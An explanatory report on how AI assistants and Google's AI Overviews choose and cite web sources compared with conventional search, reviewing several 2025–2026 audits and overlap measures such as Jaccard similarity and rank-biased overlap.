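# How AI assistants choose web sources, compared with conventional web search

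## How search engines and AI assistants arrive at their sources

A conventional web search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the user decides which to read. A search-augmented assistant is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that searches the web, writes an answer from what it finds and usually cites some of the pages. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini can all work this way. For some queries, Google also places an AI-written answer with cited links, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results. All these systems narrow an enormous number of web pages to a handful, but with an assistant most of that narrowing happens before the user sees anything.

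Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported in June 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had more than one billion. These are Google's own counts, and they include many people who never asked for an AI answer. Users cannot switch Overviews off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but they can apply a "Web" filter after a search to see only links.

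The question "is intermittent fasting safe?" can serve to follow a source through both kinds of system.

### Conventional search

Google's crawler fetches pages from across the web, and Google stores what it finds in an index. A search runs against this index, not the live web, so a page outside it cannot appear in the results. A page may be missing because the site's owner blocked the crawler or tagged the page "noindex", or because the crawler has not reached it yet. The crawler can take anywhere from several days to several months to revisit a page it already knows, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. If a hospital revised its fasting advice last week, the index may still contain the old text.

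The search engine then ranks the pages. Google's guide describes several ranking systems that work together. PageRank, which dates from the search engine's launch, uses the links between pages to help work out what they are about and which might be most helpful. It has changed a lot but is still one of the core systems. Other systems favour fresh material when the query calls for it, for instance after an earthquake. Ranking usually produces a list of ten organic results, meaning the unpaid ranked links. The results page is everything on the screen, including any adverts, video boxes and AI text.

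A page that ranks fourteenth for the fasting question is still in the index, but hardly anyone will see it. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, cite earlier research in which users rarely looked past the first ten results and often not past the first three. Finally, the reader chooses which results to open based on their titles, web addresses and snippets (short extracts from the pages). She might open the hospital's page and skip the newspaper feature and the supplement shop, but she has seen that they were there.

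### A search-augmented assistant

**The decision to search.** A chat assistant given the same question may not search at all. The model can answer from what it learned in training, without using any web sources. According to OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, ChatGPT "can choose to respond with information from the web". Popular Science's *How ChatGPT search works* explains that the system decides whether to search for each prompt, and that a user can override this by forcing a search.

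How much that judgement matters depends on the question. Kirsten and colleagues asked five AI systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. OpenAI's GPT-4o, set up to choose whether to search, ran no searches and got every answer right. The same setup did worse on a set of trending queries. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death shortly after he died, it answered that he was alive. Questions about fasting fall between these cases, because a model's training data will include plenty about fasting but nothing on a trial published after the data was collected.

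When an AI assistant searches the web, it usually writes extra queries of its own, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn" at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT search typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries before sending them to an outside search provider.

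For the fasting question, the sub-queries might be "intermittent fasting side effects", "intermittent fasting diabetes" and "intermittent fasting long-term trials" (invented but typical examples). Their wording affects which sources are found. A general explainer that ranks third for the user's own question may not rank for any of the narrower searches. A specialist page on fasting and insulin, which would never have reached the first page for the original question, now has a good chance of appearing.

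**Retrieval.** Each sub-query returns candidate pages. A retrieved source is any page the system fetches or receives at this stage, even if the user never learns of it. Which pages are available depends on whose index the system searches. Google's AI features use Google's index. ChatGPT sometimes relies on other search providers, and OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing as one that may receive queries from its business and education workspaces. When ChatGPT searches through Bing, it can't find a page that is missing from Bing's index, even if that page ranks well on Google.

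Site owners can also keep their pages out of AI answers. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, so an owner who forbids snippets excludes the page from AI answers too. Since the summer of 2026, owners have had a separate setting, described in Google's *Search generative AI control*, that withdraws a site from AI answers, both as a link and as material for the text, without affecting its ranking elsewhere in Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported that Google extended this setting to all websites worldwide on 31 August. A medical publisher can therefore rank first in the organic results for the fasting question and be absent by choice from the Overview directly above them. A reader or researcher could not tell from the results page that this is the reason.

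The model does not need the whole of every page. According to Google's guide, its systems review specific information in the retrieved pages and can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. The guide adds that site owners need not split their text into small chunks to help. It gives no criteria for preferring one passage to another. A long clinical review can be retrieved and still contribute nothing if the system does not select its paragraph on eating disorders.

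The model then writes a single answer from its sources. A source's distinctive content can be lost even when the source stays in the list of references. For example, four pages with four different warnings may become one sentence about consulting a doctor. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google says it sets a higher bar for supporting sources on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which include health, and tells users for many of these queries that expert advice is important. Google also acknowledges there that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context.

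**Citations.** Last, the system attaches links to cited sources, the pages that the answer shows the user as references. These may differ from the pages the system retrieved. ChatGPT's "Sources" panel, for example, lists cited sources together with other relevant links. OpenAI also advises users to open a cited page to check that it supports the answer, which suggests that a link alone does not establish where a sentence came from. A page may also have informed the answer without receiving a link. The fasting reader has no way to notice that page, whereas a search user could have scrolled down to it.

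### Types of system

Not every AI system goes through all these steps for every question. The most useful way to distinguish the systems is by what triggers a search or, in Google's case, an AI answer.

Google says it shows an AI Overview only when the Overview would add something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. It tries to withhold Overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, may leave them out for breaking news, and limits them where the web has little good information. Google does not publish the exact thresholds. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States between March and April 2026 and received an Overview for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. On these figures, someone who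 types "is intermittent fasting safe?" is much more likely to get an AI answer than someone who types "intermittent fasting", although trending queries are not a sample of everything people search for.

In chat assistants with optional search, the model decides whether to search. Answer engines, of which Perplexity is the best known, search every time. The table shows the behaviour Kirsten and colleagues recorded in September 2025. OpenAI and others have released newer models since, so the numbers are better evidence of how much such systems can differ than of how any of them behaves now.

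| System | What sets off a search or AI answer | Average web pages per query | Capital-city questions with a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search tool | The model, query by query | Fewer than 1 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search | Search is optional | 9 | 100% |
| GPT-4o Search | Always searches, by design | 4 | 98% |
| Perplexity Sonar | Always searches, by design | 14 | 100% |
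| Google AI Overview | Google's systems select the query | 9 | Not reported |

Gemini could choose whether to search and did so for every query about capitals, while GPT-4o Search, which is supposed to search every time, did not search for a few of them. The number of sources also varied more in AI Overviews than in organic search, which almost always returned ten results. About 15% of the Overviews drew on two pages or fewer, typically for short factual questions. Around 2% of all queries produced an Overview with more than thirty pages as sources, mostly open-ended queries such as "What jobs will AI agents replace?"

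AI Mode does not fit the scheme neatly. It answers far more queries than AI Overviews do, but can still fall back on plain links. Google acknowledges that the two features may use different models and techniques, and so may show different links for the same question. Yet it is also connecting the two for users, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of "one seamless search experience" across both. Anyone comparing "Google's AI" with "Google Search" has to specify which part of the page they examined and on what date.

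### Google's account of where Overviews get their sources

Google has published more about its sourcing than most companies. Its central claim is that AI Overviews present information "backed up by top web results". Google says that a customised Gemini model works alongside its existing ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things. By this description, Overviews build on ordinary search, so their sources should be about as good as its top results.

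The phrase leaves open which query a "top" result is top for. When the system splits one question into several queries, a page can be a top result for "intermittent fasting diabetes" but rank far lower for "is intermittent fasting safe?". "Backed up by" also doesn't mean "taken from". Google tells site owners that its AI features can display "a wider and more diverse set of helpful links" than a classic search. The two statements are compatible if the extra links come from the sub-queries. A user who read only the first statement would probably expect the links in the Overview to match the ones underneath it, but Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the cited domains were not on the first page of search results.

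Accounts differ somewhat on how Google's AI features retrieve pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* describes an Overview as a normal search with a few fan-out queries, built on the old retrieval and ranking, and AI Mode as using search but having a larger platform of its own. Search Engine Journal, reporting on a podcast in which Google's Nikola Todorovic explained fan-out, concluded that the AI features run "an entirely separate retrieval layer" above the traditional ranking. This is the outlet's interpretation, and Google's written guide fits the first account better because it attributes retrieval to the core ranking systems. The question is hard to settle from documentation. Under either account, Overviews could cite pages that the organic list omits, but neither indicates how often this happens.

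### Audits and baselines

Researchers have to study source selection from the outside. In this report, an audit means sending the same queries to two or more systems whose workings are not public, then recording and comparing the responses. The auditor controls the queries and sees the responses, but much of the process in between is usually hidden, including the sub-queries, the pages the system retrieved and discarded, and the passages it used.

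Xu and colleagues used a program that opened a browser with no history for each query, typed the query into Google one character at a time, and waited for the page to finish loading. If an Overview appeared, the program expanded it and saved its text and references, along with the first-page results displayed beside it. Site owners cannot easily get this kind of evidence from their own records. Google now tells them how often their pages appear in AI features but, as Search Engine Roundtable notes, not which queries led there.

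To interpret the saved references, an auditor needs a baseline, which is a set of sources to compare them with. Suppose the fasting answer cites a hospital, a medical journal, a fitness magazine and a YouTube video. One video in four sources might reflect a preference for video somewhere in the AI system, or it might be what anyone searching the web for fasting advice that day would have found. The list alone cannot show which explanation is right. The usual baseline is the organic results for the same query, which are easy to collect and show what the user would otherwise have seen. They may not be a fair standard for a system that wrote its own searches, and a difference between the two lists does not by itself show which is better.

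## Setting up the comparison: queries, systems and what counts as a source

An auditor has to choose the queries, a way of sending them, a rule for what counts as a source and a list of search results to compare the sources with. Researchers differ on each of these choices, enough that careful audits of the same Google product can seem to contradict one another.

### The queries

The choice of queries most clearly affects how often an AI Overview appears. Xu and colleagues received one for 13.7% of their trending queries in spring 2026. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, received one for 51.5% of a sample of real users' searches in December 2025. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and received one for 96.4%.

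More than half of the trending queries concerned sport, and the most common length was two words. Only 3.4% of the two-word queries produced an Overview, against 58.1% of those with six words or more. Questions, which trigger Overviews far more often, made up less than 8% of the set. Questions beginning with "how" produced an Overview 84.3% of the time, and those beginning with "who" did so 47.9% of the time.

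Trending queries also tend to concern recent events, for which Google says it may not show an Overview. Grossman and colleagues collected a separate set from 863 trending topics on 19 December 2025 and found an Overview rate of 8.1%. The rate was 4.8% for topics that had begun trending within the previous five days and 12.7% for older ones. Kirsten and colleagues got Overviews for only 3 of 100 trending queries in September 2025. Three audits have therefore found low rates for trending queries.

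Grossman and colleagues built their main benchmark from several types of query. Of its 11,500 queries, 5,000 come from ORCAS, a collection of real searches, and the 51.5% figure is for these alone. The rest include shopping phrases from Amazon, such as "star lamp projector galaxy", and complex questions from Reddit. The Amazon phrases produced an Overview 17.4% of the time, and the Reddit questions 94.6% of the time. The rate across the whole benchmark was 65.6%, but it depends on how many queries of each type the researchers included, and would be about 76% without ORCAS.

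To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers took 1,000 questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and cut each down to keywords ("first cell phone call"). The questions produced Overviews 86.2% of the time and the keywords 76.5%. This gap of about ten points is much smaller than the gaps between whole audits.

Audits of the same subject also differ widely in how often Overviews appear. Xu and colleagues found one for 26.6% of their 278 trending health queries, while Agnoli and colleagues found one for 96.4% of theirs. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots. The median question has 31 words, and some consist of several messages joined together. The gap is wider in politics. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of the trending political queries, which Xu and colleagues read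 as caution on Google's part. But when Grossman and colleagues asked what individual members of Congress and losing candidates were known for, 93.8% of the queries produced one. Google may well be cautious about some political searches, but a low rate among short, topical queries is weak evidence of a policy on politics in general.

How often an AI Overview appears also depends on the date and the searcher's location. Kirsten and colleagues ran six sets of queries in July and August 2025 and again in September. Their counts for the United States add up to Overviews for 65% of queries in the first run and 81% in the second, although they describe the changes as minor. In September, 160 of their 422 product queries produced an Overview when sent from an American address, compared with 42 from a German one. All the queries were in English.

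For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Li, Guan and colleagues drew 500 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing searches that Kirsten and colleagues had also sampled, and translated them into Chinese. In June and July 2026, Google showed Overviews for 97.0% of the English versions and 97.6% of the Chinese ones. The earlier audit found them for 85% of its own English sample. The difference may reflect growth over time, but the later audit also used a different random sample, a computer in Milan and a signed-in Google account. Baidu, the Chinese search engine, generated its own overviews for 82.0% of the Chinese queries and 4.0% of the English ones, so the rate for one language can be a very poor guide to the rate for another.

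Aral and colleagues covered the most countries, 243. According to Xu and colleagues, that audit used fixed benchmark queries and separate snapshots in time. A fixed set makes countries easier to compare, while a daily feed of trending queries captures events like the Oscars, when the Overview rate in the spring 2026 data jumped to 22.3%.

These rates affect all the later results, because an auditor can compare sources only when there is an AI answer that includes them. Grossman and colleagues compared sources for 7,439 of the 11,500 benchmark queries. Fewer than 90 of these came from their 500 Amazon phrases, so an average over "all queries" leans towards long, informational questions. Kirsten and colleagues sent most of the other AI systems only the queries that had produced an Overview. When they checked the full set, the average number of links per answer typically changed by no more than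 10%, which is some evidence that the filter had not distorted that result.

Researchers who create their own queries face a different problem, because the wording can affect which sources appear. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted ten consumer topics, such as laptops and credit cards, into 100 templates to make 1,000 queries, all of them requests for a ranking or a recommendation. That suits a study of shopping advice, but such wording favors review sites and "best of" lists, and there is little reason to expect the same sources for a question about fasting. Grossman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the systems they were testing, write 2,000 of their benchmark queries, and two of the researchers checked 50 of those queries by hand.

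Real chatbot questions avoid some of this artificiality, but using them means discarding a lot of data. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) started with 24,069 conversations from Search Arena, a public collection of conversations with search-enabled assistants. They kept the English messages, picked out those on politics and health, and removed questions about other countries, which left 432. Search Arena's only environmental queries were about the weather, so their other 280 questions came from elsewhere. They also treated each message in a longer conversation as a separate query, so a follow-up such as "is it safe for diabetics?" would lack the context that explains what "it" is.

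### Browser, API or chat window

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send a query and receive the result as data, without opening the page a person would see. Grossman and colleagues, Kirsten and colleagues, and Agnoli and colleagues each collected Google's results through SerpAPI, a service that runs searches for customers and can handle thousands of queries in a day or two. Xu and colleagues automated a real browser instead, and had to requeue a query, up to 20 times, whenever Google asked for proof that a human was searching.

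A service like SerpAPI may return different results from those people see. Grossman and colleagues tested this on 100 queries, comparing SerpAPI's results with those in a signed-in Chrome browser on one researcher's laptop. Because Google's sources vary from one search to the next, they measured how much two API collections differed from each other, then checked whether the browser results differed from the API results by more than that.

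Their measure was rank-biased overlap (RBO), which scores the similarity of two ranked lists from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top. For AI Overviews, the score was 0.67 both between two API collections and between browser and API. For organic results, the scores were 0.81 and 0.79. On this evidence, SerpAPI is a fair substitute for a browser. However, two searches in the signed-in browser resembled each other somewhat more, at 0.73 for Overviews and 0.89 for organic results, so an API audit may slightly overstate how much a signed-in user's sources vary.

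The check covers only Google's results page, not chat assistants, where the API and the consumer product can differ in settings that the auditor controls. Grossman and colleagues turned off Gemini's "thinking" mode and added no instructions. Kirsten and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to zero wherever they could. A person using the Gemini or ChatGPT app has not made those choices. Some of the resulting differences are easy to spot. For example, Gemini could not answer "lunch spots near me" through the API because it had no access to the user's location.

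The effect of telling an assistant to search is easier to miss. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet access to the web, but for most informational and shopping queries it returned no links until they explicitly told it to search. Without that instruction, an audit would mostly measure answers from memory, while with it, the audit measures how the model responds when told to search. Neither quite matches Claude's ordinary behaviour in its own app.

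Allaham and Diakopoulos avoided the question by submitting their queries through the user interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. This method comes closest to what users see but gives researchers less control. An API can also show steps that the chat window doesn't. Kirsten and colleagues could see, for example, that Gemini turned a question about the main goals of the Make America Healthy Again Commission into two searches, one for the commission's "goals" and one for its "objectives".

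The choice of device also affects the comparison. Grossman and colleagues simulated a mobile phone in Newark, New Jersey, for their main collection, then repeated a tenth of the queries simulating a desktop computer. The similarity between Overviews and organic results rose from an RBO of 0.23 on mobile to 0.31 on desktop. The desktop result still supports their conclusion that the two lists differ a good deal, but comparisons with other audits need to account for the device each one simulated.

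### Retrieved, displayed and cited sources

Auditors use "retrieved" and "cited" loosely. Grossman and colleagues call sources "retrieved" by an AI Overview when Google shows them to the user. Kirsten and colleagues use the word similarly for links that accompany an answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos are more exact and define a source as a unique web address that the answer cites.

Whether an audit counts all the pages an assistant retrieves or only those it cites can reverse its finding on whether the assistant's sources mostly match Google's. Suppose an assistant retrieves ten pages for the question "is intermittent fasting safe?" and cites four of them. If three of the cited pages and none of the uncited ones rank in Google's top ten, the overlap is 75% for cited sources but only 30% for retrieved ones.

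There is evidence that chat assistants' citations are an incomplete record of the sources they use. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research, including Strauss and colleagues' (2025) study of about 14,000 search-enabled conversations, showing that assistants sometimes answer without searching the live web and sometimes give citations that users cannot click. Counting citations therefore cannot distinguish an assistant that read five pages and credited none of them from one that never searched. Kirsten and colleagues could separate these cases for most of the chat systems they tested because they knew whether a search had taken place, but they had no such information for AI Overviews.

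Studies also differ in which sources they count as displayed. An AI Overview shows three sources by default, and the reader has to press "Show all" or a link icon to see the rest. Grossman and colleagues therefore analysed the top three separately from the full list, which averaged 9.24 sources. Xu and colleagues used a crawler that expanded each Overview, and found an average of 8.1. Li and colleagues recorded only what was visible without opening further panels, which should give a lower count, yet they found an average of 16.7 different websites per English-language Google Overview. Their queries, dates and method of recognising a source on the screen were also different, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the higher count.

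Some answers cite no sources, including 327 of the 3,481 Overviews in the health audit. These responded to longer questions, averaging 73.5 words against 40.5 for the rest. Agnoli and colleagues also judged how much harm a bad answer to each question could do, and 17.6% of Overviews on high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. Audits normally drop such answers when comparing sources, so the resulting averages describe only the Overviews that cite something. In health, that leaves out a group for which sourcing matters a great deal.

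Agnoli and colleagues wanted to score the text of each page, so they also excluded videos, Reddit and Quora threads, and any page their software could not read. They removed videos from both the Overviews' citations and the search results. Of 26,805 pages cited by Overviews, 23,657 remained. These exclusions are reasonable for judging whether a medical article names its author, but they prevented the audit from detecting even a strong preference for YouTube.

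A page can also be "cited" in a narrower sense, as the source for a particular statement. When checking whether sources supported an Overview, Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the Overview. Agnoli and colleagues accepted support only from the pages that Google had attached to the same paragraph or bullet point as the claim. Under the second rule, a correct sentence with its link in the wrong place counts as unsupported, so two audits could reach different results for the same Overview even if they agreed on the facts.

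### Pages or websites

A search engine might rank the Mayo Clinic's general guide to fasting while an AI answer cites the same clinic's article on fasting and diabetes. The two sources match if an auditor compares domains (the website's name, such as mayoclinic.org), but not if the auditor compares full web addresses. Kirsten and colleagues made both comparisons and, as one would expect, found more overlap by domain.

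Comparing sources by page is better for checking whether readers get the same information, because two articles from one clinic may give different advice. The domain makes more sense for studying which publishers gain or lose visibility. On very large platforms, though, a domain match means little, since two answers that both cite youtube.com might rely on different videos, one by a cardiologist and the other by someone selling supplements.

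Page addresses need cleaning before any comparison. Google often adds text to the end of a cited page's address so that the browser jumps to the relevant passage. Unless the auditor removes it, a program will treat the cited page and the same page in the search results as different pages. Chen and colleagues reduced every address to its registrable domain, the part of the name that an owner registers, which solves this problem but loses all information about the specific page.

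The studies also define "domain" differently. Agnoli and colleagues compared pages by address when measuring overlap, but when counting websites they grouped everything under nih.gov, including the PubMed database and the pages of individual American health institutes. Li and colleagues kept subdomains separate. They counted Baidu's encyclopedia, question-and-answer service and publishing platform as three sources, although all have addresses ending in baidu.com, because users see them as separate services. Merging them would have made Baidu's reliance on its own material look even greater.

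Li and colleagues worked at the level of websites because neither search engine consistently shows full addresses. They pooled all the websites that appeared in one setting, such as Google in Chinese, and compared that pool with the pool from another setting. Most audits instead compare the two source lists for each query and then average the results. A website may appear in both pools for unrelated queries, so the overlap figures from the two methods are not interchangeable.

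### The search results on the other side

Studies differ in how many conventional search results they compare with the AI answer's sources. Agnoli and colleagues used the first five organic results, excluding videos, reasoning that people seldom read further. Chen and colleagues used the top ten. Kirsten and colleagues used both the top ten and the top hundred, so they could check whether a source missing from the first page appeared further down Google's ranking. Grossman and colleagues used the first page as returned by SerpAPI, which averaged 8.75 results.

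Xu and colleagues also say that they used the first page, but they collected far more than ten organic results from each one. Their dataset has 241,710 links from about 7,560 results pages, or roughly 32 per page. About half of the links led to social and video platforms, which suggests that the crawler also collected links from video and social media boxes. Their "top ten" is the first ten links in the order they stored them, so it may not match the ten organic results that another audit would use.

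A longer list of search results is more likely to include a source that the AI cited. In the spring 2026 data, the share of an Overview's domains that also appeared in search rose from 31.5% when only the first five links were counted to 70.2% for the whole page. Whether the Overviews or the search results had the more credible sources on average also depended on which list was used.

With some measures, a longer search list lowers the score instead. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If an Overview cites eight pages and all of them appear in the search list, the score reaches its maximum, which is 8/10, or 0.8, against ten results, 8/32, or 0.25, against 32 links, and 0.08 against a hundred results. A low Jaccard score may therefore be due only to a long search list. Grossman and colleagues largely avoid this problem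 because their lists were of similar length.

A simple percentage is easier to read, provided the auditor says what it is a percentage of. Xu and colleagues report the percentage of the Overview's sources that appear in search. Agnoli and colleagues report the percentage of the top five search results that appear in the Overview, and this figure can rise just because the Overview cites more pages.

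### The main audits side by side

The table lists these choices. The audits by Allaham and Diakopoulos and by Li and colleagues compare AI systems with one another, not with organic results, so they don't directly measure how AI systems differ from conventional search.

| Audit | When | Queries | AI systems | Search list | Unit compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | July–August and September 2025 | 4,706 on general topics, politics, science, products and trends | AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Search, GPT-4o with search tool, Perplexity Sonar | Google top 10 and top 100 | Page and domain |
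| Grossman and colleagues | 7–8 December 2025 | 11,500, plus separate political and trending sets | AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google first page, 8.75 results on average | Page |
| Chen and colleagues | Published March 2026 | 1,000 consumer rankings, plus smaller sets | GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity Sonar Pro | Google top 10 | Domain |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March–21 April 2026 | 55,393 trending queries | AI Overviews | All links on Google's first page, about 32 | Domain |
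| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Published 2026 | 712 on politics, health and the environment | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | None | Page and domain |
| Li and colleagues | 20 June–10 July 2026 | 500, each in English and Chinese | AI overviews on Google and Baidu | None | Domain, with subdomains separate |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16–18 September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | AI Overviews | Google top 5 without videos | Page |

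OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the chat models used in these comparisons (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) with newer ones. Kirsten and colleagues tested GPT-4o with an optional search tool, using a version from August 2024 that was already more than a year old when they ran their queries.

AI Overviews can change over time, and these audits identify the version they tested only by date. The most recent, the health audit of September 2026, covers one subject over three days. Any difference between its results and those of the 2025 audits could be partly due to changes Google has made since, not only to the long medical questions it used. Separating the two effects would require running the older query sets again.

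## Measuring how far AI sources differ from search results

Auditors measure the overlap between an AI answer's sources and the search results for the same query. For Google's AI Overviews alone, audits have produced figures from 18% to 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

### The overlap measures

Suppose Google lists ten pages for "is intermittent fasting safe?" and an assistant cites four pages, three of which are among Google's ten. The shared pages make up 75% of the assistant's sources but only 30% of Google's results. Jaccard similarity divides the three shared pages by the eleven different pages in the two lists, which gives 0.27.

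The 75% figure is useful to a reader who wants to know whether the assistant went beyond what Google would have shown her. The 30% figure matters more to someone whose page ranks well in Google and who wonders how often such pages also appear in AI answers. Jaccard similarity is calculated the same way whichever list comes first, which is convenient for comparing several systems in pairs, but you can't tell from a low score which list the unmatched pages are in.

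The health audit of September 2026 has enough detail to calculate all three. Agnoli and colleagues found 6,412 pages in both the Overviews and the top five search results, 8,031 only in the search results and 17,245 only in the Overviews.

| Measure | Formula | Fasting example | Health audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI sources found in search | shared ÷ AI sources | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% | 6,412 ÷ 23,657 = 27.1% |
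| Share of search results cited | shared ÷ search results | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 6,412 ÷ 14,443 = 44.4% |
| Jaccard similarity | shared ÷ (AI sources + search results − shared) | 3 ÷ 11 = 0.27 | 6,412 ÷ 31,688 = 0.20 |

Agnoli and colleagues report the 44.4%, and the other two figures follow from their counts. They give less weight to the 17,245 pages that only the Overviews cited, because they kept only the first five search results while an Overview could cite any number of pages. That seems right, since some of those pages probably ranked below fifth and would have matched if the list had been longer.

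When two lists differ in length, their Jaccard similarity can't exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer, so a score is easier to interpret when compared with that maximum. Four sources and ten search results can score at most 0.4, so the 0.27 in the fasting example is two-thirds of the maximum. The health audit compared 14,443 search results with 23,657 Overview sources, so the maximum was about 0.61, and the actual score of 0.20 is a third of that. The share of AI sources found in search was also limited to 61%, because there were too few search results to match the rest.

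None of these measures takes account of order. RBO does, by checking the agreement between two lists at every depth:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is 1 if the two lists have the same page in first place and 0 if they don't. A₂ is the fraction of the top two that they share, A₃ the fraction of the top three, and so on. p lies between 0 and 1 and controls how fast the weights shrink. Grossman and colleagues set it to 0.9, as the measure's inventors advise for search engines that return about ten results. The first ten places then carry roughly 86% of the weight. Real lists end, so programs usually calculate the score as if agreement stayed at the same level after the last item.

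If two lists of ten pages have only one page in common, their RBO is 0.27 when both rank that page first and 0.04 when both rank it last. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.05 in either case, since they share one page out of nineteen. RBO is therefore closer to what a person reading from the top would notice.

### How much the lists overlap

Grossman and colleagues made the most direct comparison, matching individual pages across three Google products. Average Jaccard similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and search, 0.16 between Gemini and search, and 0.11 between Overviews and Gemini. The rank-biased overlap (RBO) scores were 0.23, 0.21 and 0.15, respectively. Differences in list length explain very little of the low similarity. Gemini's lists averaged 9.68 sources, only slightly more than the other two, so the highest possible Jaccard similarity for each pair was at least 0.9.

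If two lists each have about nine pages, a score of 0.18 means they share two or three of them, or around 30% of each list, not 18%. That is still little agreement between two boxes on the same results page. The researchers were more surprised by the score of 0.11 between Overviews and Gemini, because Google builds its Overviews with a lightweight Gemini model. A publisher whose pages often appear in Overviews can't assume that Gemini will cite them too.

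The averages hide a good deal of variation between types of query, as these Jaccard scores show:

| Query type | Overviews and search | Gemini and search | Overviews and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' searches | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Amazon shopping phrases | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Product comparisons | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Product questions | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debate questions | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
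| Complex questions from Reddit | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Local searches ("near me") | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Factual questions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| The same questions as keywords | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| All queries | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Shopping queries have the lowest scores in nearly every column, although the row for Amazon phrases is based on fewer than 90 queries. One likely reason is that hundreds of shops and review sites could serve a search for a product such as a star projector, so two systems can each choose suitable pages without choosing the same ones. Overviews came closest to search on debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, but Gemini remained far from it. Turning a question into keywords did not change the overlap, but it did change how often an Overview appeared.

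An audit by Chen and colleagues also found low overlap for shopping. Across its product-ranking queries, the average Jaccard similarity with the domains in Google's top ten was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. The Gemini figure is close to the 0.08 and 0.10 in the table above for product comparisons and product questions, which come from the same model. It should be somewhat higher because it counts matching domains, which are more common than the matching pages counted in the table.

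For GPT-4o the median was zero, so on more than half of the 1,000 queries it cited no site from Google's top ten. The low overlap doesn't seem to be the result of GPT-4o citing too few pages. In a separate set of 100 queries about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues collected 670 different pages from GPT-4o and 608 from Perplexity. If the ranking queries followed the same pattern, GPT-4o had at least as many chances to match Google as Perplexity did but matched it about a quarter as often.

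The same audit compared questions about famous brands ("Nike or Adidas: which is better?") with niche questions about less familiar ones ("Aeropress or Chemex: which is better for coffee?"). Overlap with Google was three to four percentage points higher on the niche questions for Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. For GPT-4o it rose from 1.3% to 1.9%, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues argue that a narrow topic has fewer sites worth citing, so any two systems are more likely to cite the same ones. The supporting evidence is modest, since the assistants' sources overlapped with one another only 1.1 points more on niche questions. Still, the argument is consistent with the suggestion that overlap is lowest where there are many suitable pages.

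Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results and 27% were missing from the top hundred. If the AI system reads further down the ranking than people do, that could explain the 26% of domains that were in the top hundred but not the top ten, but not the 27% that were outside the top hundred.

About a quarter of the websites cited in an AI Overview were missing from Google's top hundred results, but for individual pages the figure was more than 40%. The gap is probably because Google's list often included a different page from the same site. Two accurate summaries of this audit can therefore seem to contradict each other if one counts websites and the other counts pages.

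The results for the chat systems are less clear. Kirsten and colleagues describe Gemini's overlap with search as substantially lower than that of Overviews in the main text, but as the highest of all the systems in an appendix. There they put it at more than 75% of Google's top hundred links for the queries from Bing, which is impossible as worded because Gemini cited only about nine pages per query. The figure may be the share of Gemini's own links that appeared in the top hundred, but the contradiction would remain, so it is safer to rely on the other two audits for Gemini. GPT-4o with an optional search tool had close to zero overlap, but it hardly ever searched on most of the query sets, so its score reflects a shortage of sources more than an unusual choice of them.

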